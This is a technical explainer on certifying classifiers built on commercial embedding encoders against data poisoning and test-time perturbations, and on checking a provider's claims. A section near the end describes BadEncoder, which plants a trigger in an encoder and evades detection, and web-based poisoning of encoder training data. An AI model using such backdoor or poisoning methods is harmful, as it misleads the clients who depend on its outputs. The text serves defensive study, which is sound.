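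The head must then limit the effect of T arbitrary embeddings. A head that represents each class by its average embedding fails to do this, because one sufficiently distant embedding can move the average anywhere. Ordinary linear heads are hard to certify. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) finds the exact number of changed labels that a linear classifier can withstand, but only on small datasets, because the integer program it solves can take exponential time. For larger datasets, it computes a lower bound by adding the results from separate parts. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) extends exact certification to a broad class of attacks on standard training. A client with thousands of examples will usually do better with a head designed to limit each example's influence.

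### Votes among neighbours

The simplest such head finds the k training embeddings nearest to the test embedding and takes a vote among their labels. Suppose eight of ten neighbours vote "stop" and two vote "give way". At worst, altering one training example replaces a "stop" vote with a "give way" vote, which reduces the lead by two. Two alterations leave "stop" ahead by six to four, and a third produces a tie. The certified poisoning size is therefore 2, or 3 if the client's rule for ties favours "stop".

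Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved this for any number of neighbours. If the winner has s_a votes, the runner-up has s_b and ties go against the winner, the size is

⌈(s_a − s_b) / 2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The result is certain, and the client needs only one query per training photograph and one per test photograph.

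A client can sometimes certify more by considering several test pictures together. An attacker who can alter three training examples may be able to flip the label of either of two pictures but not both, so at least one label is safe. Jia and colleagues prove such joint guarantees for a vote among all the training examples within a fixed distance of the test picture. With 1,000 altered examples, the joint guarantees raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits by 15.1%.

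### Votes among separate heads

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) predicts labels by a vote among many classifiers. A hash function turns each training example into a number that determines its partition, and the client trains one classifier on each partition. Adding or removing an example affects only one partition, so it can change only one vote. Altering an example can change two, because the new version may belong to a different partition. If 81 of 100 classifiers vote "stop" and 19 vote "give way", the prediction remains "stop" after up to 30 additions or removals, or up to 15 alterations.

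On a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, this method certified at least half of the test images against 20 additions or removals of training examples, or against 176 label changes if the attacker could change only labels. In the label-only case, every classifier can safely learn from all the training images without their labels, because the attacker can't alter the images. A client with a provider's encoder doesn't need its own images to learn good features, so all the heads can share the encoder even if the attacker replaces whole images.

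The vote count assumes that a single bad example is enough to change a head's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each head. The heads use kernel regression, in which each class's score is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the embeddings. The client can therefore work out how many labels an attacker must change to flip each head, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote.

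On CIFAR10 with a frozen encoder, ten heads withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 heads withstood 173. Splitting the data into many small parts can therefore fail to use the robustness of the individual heads. The calculation covers only changed labels, because an altered image would also change the weights.

### A trimmed mean with five examples

Wang and colleagues designed FCert for clients with only a few examples per class. For each class, the client measures the distance from the test embedding to each of the K training embeddings and sorts the distances. It discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest and averages the rest, then chooses the class with the smallest average.

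Take K = 5 and K′ = 1, and let the attacker alter one example in each class (T = 1).

| Class | Clean distances | Trimmed mean | Worst change | Trimmed mean after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 becomes 100 | (3 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4 |
| give way | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 8 becomes 0 | (4 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5 |

The "stop" average can't rise above 4, because the client would discard the 100 however large the attacker made it. The "give way" average can't fall below 5, so "stop" wins whatever the attacker does with the two examples. With an ordinary average, the 100 would have raised the "stop" score from 3 to 22.8.

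In general, T alterations in a class shift the window of retained distances by T places, up for the winning class and down for its rivals. This holds if T is at most K′, which must be less than half of K. With K′ = 2, only the middle distance remains, and the same example is safe against any two alterations in total. The attacker can raise "stop" to 5 while "give way" stays at 6, move them to 4 and 5, or leave "stop" at 3 and lower "give way" to 4, but "stop" has the smaller distance in each case. The proof assumes that each class still has K examples after the attack.

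Wang and colleagues also prove that the certified size is the largest possible, because an attacker can carry out the worst attack using only copies of pictures the client already has. Replacing some of the nearby "stop" examples with copies of the most distant one reaches the upper limit, and copying the nearest "give way" example reaches the lower one. Access to the encoder's weights would therefore not improve this certificate, though it can greatly improve a certificate against changes to the test picture.

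The experiments included text embeddings from OpenAI's and Google's commercial services, where FCert certified more predictions than nearest-neighbour and partition votes did. Without an attack, its accuracy was similar to ordinary few-shot methods. For the mapping company, embedding 5,000 training photographs would cost $0.50 at the price assumed earlier, and each test photograph would need one more query.

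### Adding the names of the classes

Some encoders, such as CLIP, place pictures and texts in the same space, so a client can also compare a photograph with the words "a photo of a stop sign". An attacker who alters training pictures can't change that text. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use it in a method called LeFCert. The score for each class is

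P + λ · Q · (distance from the test picture to the class's text).

P is the trimmed sum of the distances from the test picture to the training examples, Q is the trimmed mean of the distances from the examples to the text, and λ is a fixed weight. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. The attacker can affect P and Q, and the client bounds both by shifting the windows as in FCert. The distances must run from smallest to largest, as in the paper's proof. The printed theorem sorts them from largest to smallest, which would swap the upper and lower bounds.

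Lai and colleagues tested the method with CLIP on five classes with ten examples each. T is now the total number of altered examples.

| Dataset | Method | No attack | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |

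Each percentage comes from 50 test pictures, so the difference between 92% and 70% on Tiered-ImageNet is 11 pictures. A test with 500 pictures gave a similar lead, 85% against 64%, but it used only one choice of classes and training examples. Both methods fail at T = 5 because the attacker can then alter half of the examples in one class.

In practice, the attacker has to choose one set of alterations for all the test pictures. Taking this into account raised LeFCert's certified accuracy on the 500 Tiered-ImageNet pictures from 71% to 85% at T = 4.

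### Small changes to many examples

If an attacker can alter more than half of a class's training examples, but only by changes too small to notice, treating the altered embeddings as arbitrary gives no certificate. The client then needs to know how far a small change to an example can move its embedding, so the certificate again depends on the encoder's sensitivity.

Lai and colleagues therefore use a smoothed encoder, which denoises 1,000 noisy copies of each picture with a diffusion model and averages their embeddings. With σ = 1 and each perturbation limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.1, an altered embedding can move by at most 0.08. On Tiered-ImageNet at T = 7, this variant had a certified accuracy of 48%, while FCert and the other baselines had 0%.

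The comparison is uneven because the baselines let the attacker replace the seven pictures completely and change their labels, while the variant keeps the labels fixed and limits changes to the pictures. On pictures of this size, a limit of 0.1 lets an attacker change at most 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each. At T = 3, the variant certified 74% of pictures against changes this small, while basic LeFCert certified 92% against arbitrary changes.

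The 48% figure may also be too high. The paper corrects for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of single numbers, but the method uses the distance between two average vectors. For an average of 1,000 embeddings with 1,024 numbers each, Wu and colleagues' bound for whole vectors allows an error of 0.19, more than twice the movement the attacker can cause.

Smoothing the mapping company's training set would take 5 million queries and cost $500, and each new photograph would need another 1,000 queries. The denoiser adds computing time. Ten rounds of the Tiered-ImageNet test took about an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds for basic LeFCert.

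### What a pre-trained encoder adds

Good embeddings strengthen several certified defences. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on STL10 in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. STL10, like the mapping company's collection, has 5,000 training pictures in ten classes. They tested nearest neighbours and bagging, which takes a vote among classifiers trained on random samples of the data. The certified sizes they report are averages over correctly classified pictures.

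| Method | Accuracy without CLIP | Accuracy with CLIP | Certified size without CLIP | Certified size with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 55.9% | 97.9% | 5.0 | 70.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23.0% | 96.3% | 14.3 | 138.7 |

With CLIP, each voter can be accurate after training on only a few examples, so the client can give each one a small sample. A poisoned example then affects fewer voters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) makes the related argument that a much stronger poisoning defence should lead to a way of learning from less data.

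Randomized smoothing benefits from CLIP too, but much of that benefit requires access to the weights. When Liu and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on noisy pictures, the smoothed classifier reached 61.2% accuracy and an ACR of 0.91, with misclassified pictures counted as zero. Training only the head gave 39.0% and 0.32. For bagging, retraining the encoder raised the average certified size only from 70.3 to 71.0. A remote client loses very little when it defends against poisoning because the encoder still receives the clean pictures it was built for.

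### When the test picture changes too

A large poisoning size does not protect against changes to the test image. Trimming removes a few bad distances, but moving the test embedding can change every distance at once. An image whose label withstands 100 altered training examples might still get a different label after an invisible change to its own pixels.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a test-time certificate, but leave this to future work. One way is to use the fact that, with ordinary ℓ2 distances, each trimmed mean changes by at most m when the test embedding moves by m. In the worked example, the worst averages after poisoning are 4 for "stop" and 5 for "give way", so "stop" still wins if the test embedding moves by less than 0.5. This feature radius holds even with one altered example per class, but the client still has to convert it into an input radius.

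A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test picture. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training pictures and labels them all "speed limit", then puts the same square on a stop sign. A poisoning certificate for the picture with the square proves that the altered training examples didn't change the prediction for that picture. The square itself may still have had an effect, since a head trained on clean data might also misread the sign.

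All these certificates assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder. If it contains a backdoor, even unaltered training examples may have misleading embeddings, so a limit on the number of altered examples no longer limits the damage.

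## What the client must take on trust from the provider

Qu and colleagues designed their conversion API to protect only against an attacker who changes the picture the client wants to classify. Their threat model does not include a provider that makes mistakes or lies. If the provider's software has a bug, or the provider replaces its encoder after the client has finished certifying, the certificate can be false even if the mathematics is right.

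### Checking a returned radius with queries

Suppose the client sends a photograph x with a feature radius of 0.6, and the conversion API returns an input radius of 0.2. The provider is promising that no perturbation shorter than 0.2 moves the embedding by 0.6 or more. The client can test this by picking a perturbation δ shorter than 0.2, sending x + δ to the ordinary service, and measuring the distance between the new embedding and the original embedding f(x). A distance of 0.6 or more refutes the radius, even if the label stays the same. With 8-bit files, the client has to build δ from whole brightness steps.

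These checks cannot confirm the radius, however many the client runs, just as no number of queries can certify an arbitrary encoder. Random checks can miss even a large error. Suppose an encoder responds to changes in only one direction, and the returned radius is 100 times too large. The worst perturbation of that length moves the embedding by 100 times the feature radius. A typical random perturbation of the same length has a component in the sensitive direction that is only 1/388 of its length, so it moves the embedding by about a quarter of the feature radius and passes. A client that made 1,000 random checks would miss the error about nine times in ten.

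If all 1,000 checks pass, the client can conclude with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 0.7% of random perturbations of that length break the promise. Such checks would expose a bug that makes most radii badly wrong, but an attacker needs to find only one perturbation that breaks the promise. The client can run a harder test by attacking an open encoder, or its own imitation of the provider's, and trying the resulting perturbations on the real service.

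A published Lipschitz constant L is easier to check, because the client can test it on any two pictures. If their embeddings are further apart than L times the distance between the pictures, L is too small. The mapping company's 5,000 training photographs give about 12.5 million pairs to test, with no extra queries. But different photographs are far apart, and the embeddings may change fastest over short distances, so the test could miss that L is too small.

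### Proving the radius without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that uses one to prove bounds from CROWN while keeping the weights secret.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the provider from switching to other weights later.
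2. It runs CROWN in the usual way, including the slow search for good straight-line bounds on each neuron.
3. It proves that these lines really are bounds, which takes four inequalities per neuron, and that the matrix arithmetic leads from them to the stated result.
4. The client checks the proof.

The proof leaves out the search for the lines, which saves most of the work. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA takes five minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it. Zhong and colleagues report that earlier work on the related problem of fairness could handle only about 100 parameters.

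PANDA proves statements about labels, but its general form also suits a conversion API because it can prove upper limits on any weighted sums of the network's outputs. If the sums are each feature and its negative, the proof limits how far every feature can rise or fall, which takes 512 limits for 256 features. The client can then combine these limits itself.

The published version covers an ℓ∞ ball, in which every pixel value may change by up to ε. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε fits inside it, so the proof would still be valid. But for the mapping company's photographs, the ℓ∞ ball also contains perturbations of length 388ε, so the limits would be far too wide. An ℓ2 version would need the length of each row of coefficients instead of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Such proofs can handle the squares and sums this requires.

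The encoder that Qu and colleagues tested has about 550,000 parameters, well within the size PANDA can handle. The image part of Mistral's open encoder is about 140 times larger than the networks PANDA has handled. PANDA may also not suit this type of network, because Zhong and colleagues describe their method for networks whose activation functions act on one number at a time, which excludes attention. At five minutes each, proofs for 1,000 photographs would take 83 hours.

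The proof applies to the committed weights, but the client still needs assurance that the provider uses those weights to compute its embeddings. The provider could prove this too, as most work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning covers inference and training, but each embedding would need its own proof. PANDA replaces real numbers with scaled integers, so it certifies a rounded version of the network. A service that runs the network in ordinary floating-point arithmetic returns slightly different embeddings from the certified version.

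*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a provider with a model and a client with a picture compute a certified bound together, without either seeing the other's data. The computation takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds and gives the same result as it would if the data were shared openly. The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so the system keeps the client's picture private but doesn't protect the client from a provider that enters the wrong weights.

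Trusted hardware can link the certificate to the embedding service. Some processors have a protected mode in which they sign a record of the program and data they have loaded. If the provider ran both the service and CROWN in this mode, the client could check that both used the same weights file. The method adds little computing time, so CROWN is still what limits the size of the encoder. But the client has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have broken several generations of this hardware.

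### Updates and retirements

A certificate is useful only while the provider is still serving the encoder it describes. According to Google's Gemini API release notes (2026), the company announced on 3 December 2025 that it would shut down its text-embedding-004 model and did so on 14 January 2026, which gave clients six weeks to switch. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists a retirement date of 1 April 2027 for the same model on the company's other platform, and for the older multimodalembedding@001, which a company with photographs might well use.

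After Google Cloud retires a model, requests for it typically return an error, so the client finds out. Automatic rerouting is more dangerous for certificates because requests still seem to work normally. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, reports that requests for the preview version of Gemini Embedding 2 have gone to the final version since 6 November 2026. Google told clients that both versions use the same embedding space and that they do not need to re-index their stored vectors.

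That assurance is enough for searching a photo archive, where small differences rarely matter. It is not enough for a certificate, because encoders with matching embeddings can still differ greatly in sensitivity. If the provider could prove that the two versions never differ by more than a known distance on any picture, the client could keep the old radius with a small reduction. Otherwise, the client has to certify again.

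To certify again, the mapping company must re-embed its training photographs, train a new head and repeat the certification queries for its test photographs. It can keep the labels already on the map. Their certificates still hold for the old classifier, as long as the company recorded the model version and settings with each radius.

### Which encoder is answering?

Providers don't announce every change, so researchers have developed tests, nearly all for language models, to check which model an API serves. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They compare the answers position by position to see whether two from different sources match less often than two from the same source. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compressed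 weights or hidden watermarks. In audits costing less than a dollar each, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by using the probabilities that some services return with each word fragment. The method sends a single letter and compares the average probabilities over time. It can detect a single step of additional training, and hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year. The study followed 189 endpoints for more than four months, and six of the providers had between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. Where a service returns only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tracks responses to prompts for which the model's most likely outputs have nearly equal probability,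 and demonstrates this on 131 endpoints.

An embedding client has an easier task because the service returns the encoder's full output vector every time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a way to identify a language model from its complete output scores but calls it impractical because no well-known provider returns them in full. The mapping company could store the embeddings of 100 photographs, then resend the photographs each day and compare the new embeddings with the stored ones, for $3.65 a year. An ordinary update changes most of an encoder's weights, so it would probably shift all 100 embeddings by more than the usual variation between runs.

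A provider may also replace the model for only some requests, for example to save money at busy times. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single answer reveals this. If another encoder handles 1% of requests at random, there is a 37% chance that 100 test photographs all miss it, and the company needs 688 to bring that chance below one in a thousand. *API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate setting. A client with the original encoder's embeddings on file doesn't need this approach.

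A dishonest provider could also recognise the test photographs and send them to the original encoder. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test queries that look like ordinary traffic. The mapping company could draw its test photographs from past uploads and use each one only once.

Passing such a test is evidence only about the pictures the client sent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of language models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service.

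Smoothing tolerates some substitution of the encoder. If the provider sends a fixed 10% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper encoder, the mixture counts as one random classifier, and the smoothing theorem still applies to its votes. If the share depends on the time of day, votes collected at night don't describe the classifier that answers at noon. A radius from the conversion API covers only the encoder that the provider ran CROWN on, so it doesn't apply to requests that another encoder handles.

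### Variation between runs and rounded embeddings

Even an unchanged encoder can return slightly different embeddings for the same picture. Chauvin and colleagues give two reasons for this in language models, and both apply to embedding services. The service processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the rounding of each result. Successive requests may also run on different processors.

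Let η be an upper limit on the distance between the vector that the service returns and the exact embedding f(x) that the provider's calculation describes. The client computes R_F around the vector it received, which may be up to η from f(x). The vector for an attacked picture may be up to η from f(x + δ). The two returned vectors therefore lie at most

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ + 2η

apart. The label is safe if this is less than R_F, so the client subtracts 2η from R_F before it requests a conversion or divides by a Lipschitz constant. For the same reason, a spot check refutes the provider's answer only if the measured movement reaches the full R_F.

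How much the feature radius shrinks depends on how coarsely the service rounds the embedding. For an embedding of length 1 in the common 16-bit half-precision format, the rounding error η is about 0.0005, and a feature radius of 0.6 becomes 0.599. The bfloat16 format keeps fewer digits and gives 0.592. If the service rounds each number in a 1,024-number embedding to two decimal places, η is 0.16 and the feature radius falls to 0.28.

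These figures cover only the rounding of the final vector. Errors from earlier layers can be larger, and the client can't find their limit by sending one picture many times, because the largest difference it observes may not be the largest possible. The provider therefore has to supply η. With smoothing, the client doesn't need η if the errors are independent between queries. Strictly, this independence condition is a reason not to send all the noisy copies of a picture in one batch.

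Rounding on the client's side can also invalidate a certificate. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed that a search near the edge of the certified region can find perturbations shorter than the computed radius that still change the label. The search succeeded for more than half of the random linear classifiers they tried, even though the radius formula for a linear classifier is mathematically exact. Their remedy is to use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit through every step, and to certify only the lower limit of the radius.

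Voráček and Hein (2023) found a similar gap in randomized smoothing. Floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced, so the last digits of x + ε contain traces of x, and a classifier can be built to use them. In their example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although a perturbation of length 0.8 changed the label. They repaired the method by using noise that the computer can represent exactly, with almost no loss of speed. A client that uploads 8-bit pictures is much less exposed, because rounding to 256 levels erases the last digits before the picture reaches the encoder.

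### A backdoor in the encoder

The certificate can also be sound while the encoder itself is compromised. Gong (2023), in *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, describes BadEncoder, an attack that adds a hidden trigger to an encoder. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a white square, and one reference picture of the label it wants, such as a 60 mph sign. It then retrains the encoder so that

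- every picture with the square gets nearly the same embedding as the reference picture,
- the reference picture keeps its old embedding, and
- pictures without the square keep theirs.

The attacker doesn't need the client's classification head or training data. On German traffic signs, a classifier labelled 81.84% of ordinary pictures correctly when built on the clean encoder and 82.27% when built on the backdoored one, so the client would see no drop in accuracy. The attack also worked on CLIP. Gong reports that one detection method failed to find the backdoor and that another did little better than guessing.

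Suppose someone sticks a white square on a stop sign. The embedding is then close to that of the 60 mph sign, and probably far from any of the head's decision boundaries. In that case the feature radius is large, and the input radius is also large if the encoder is stable around the picture. The certificate correctly proves that small changes to the picture won't alter the label "60 mph".

This is consistent with the certificate for the clean photograph. A square 20 pixels wide covers 1,200 colour values, and brightening each by half its range gives a perturbation of length 17, far larger than any radius the company can certify. The clean certificate rules out triggers shorter than its radius, so a backdoor can't use a nearly invisible trigger on a photograph with a large enough certified radius.

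An honest provider may sell a backdoored or poisoned encoder without knowing it. In a second attack that Gong describes, the attacker only plants pictures on the internet for the provider to collect. Poisoning 1% of the training pictures made classifiers mislabel a chosen picture in 50% to 90% of trials, depending on the task. The daily comparison of stored embeddings may catch a backdoor added later, but it can't catch one present from the start. For important signs, the mapping company could require that heads on encoders from two unrelated providers agree, since a trigger for one encoder is unlikely to work on the other.

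### The case that certification is not security

Cullen and colleagues argue more broadly that certificates measure the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, which people mistake for the distance to the nearest attack. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then protects the wrong label. Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% of the votes. At σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 for every picture.

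Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. They add that attackers can choose changes that the norm measures badly, such as rotations, and that many certified radii are too small to exclude invisible perturbations. If users hear "guaranteed" and drop their other precautions, certification becomes what Cullen and colleagues call "security theater".

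Part of this argument goes too far, because a certificate around the received picture also covers the clean one if its radius is at least the attacker's limit. The certificate then proves that the attack did not change the label, which the absence of a certificate cannot show. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker's limit is known, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can know that limit. A driver can upload a completely different picture to the mapping company, so the company's certificates help only against attackers who have a reason to keep their changes small, such as getting past a human check.

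Cullen and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is that any improvement in robustness is worth having, even if it leaves other attacks open. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to create complacency that outweighs the benefit. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, and the size of the effect is unknown. The second reply is that certification is still a tool for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists pass their results on to managers and customers who may not understand them. The remedy for both problems is to state the limits with the result: the norm, the radius, the encoder version, and the share of pictures that are both classified correctly and certified.

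### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

A client can obtain some of the missing facts by contract, and the EU's AI Act requires such a contract for high-risk systems. Article 25(4) obliges the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to set out in writing the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate, so the contract could have to cover facts about an encoder's stability. But the Act doesn't mention Lipschitz constants or certified radii, and it protects trade secrets. The mapping company would be covered only if its classifier counted as high-risk, for example as a safety component in managing road traffic. As adopted in 2024, the Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027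 for those in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to inform customers since 2 August 2025. These duties may not apply to a pure embedding model, because the Commission's guidelines associate the term "general-purpose" with models that generate text, images or video.

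### Assumptions by method

The certified labels of every method in the table are trustworthy only if the encoder has no backdoor and the attacker stays within the stated limit.

| Method | Figures from the provider | When the encoder must stay the same | Needs η | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on noisy copies, with or without a denoiser | none | while the client collects the votes | no, if errors are independent | fresh, secret noise; error probability α |
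| Averaging the embeddings of noisy copies | none | from the first copy to the last use of the average | no, if errors are independent | fresh, secret noise; error probability α |
| Predicting the vote from one query | none | from training the surrogate onwards | no | unaltered pictures from the calibration source |
| Proxy certificates | none | from calibration onwards | no | clean pictures from the calibration source; errors limited only on average |
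| Conversion API | an input radius for each picture | across both services | yes | correct software at the provider; α if the head is smoothed |
| Published Lipschitz constant | one constant for all pictures | from publication onwards | yes | a proven upper bound; α if the head is smoothed |
| Poisoning certificates | none | from the first training picture to the last test picture | no | at most T altered examples; an encoder fixed beforehand |
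| White-box certification of an open encoder | the weights | under the client's control | for the client's own rounding | correct verification software |
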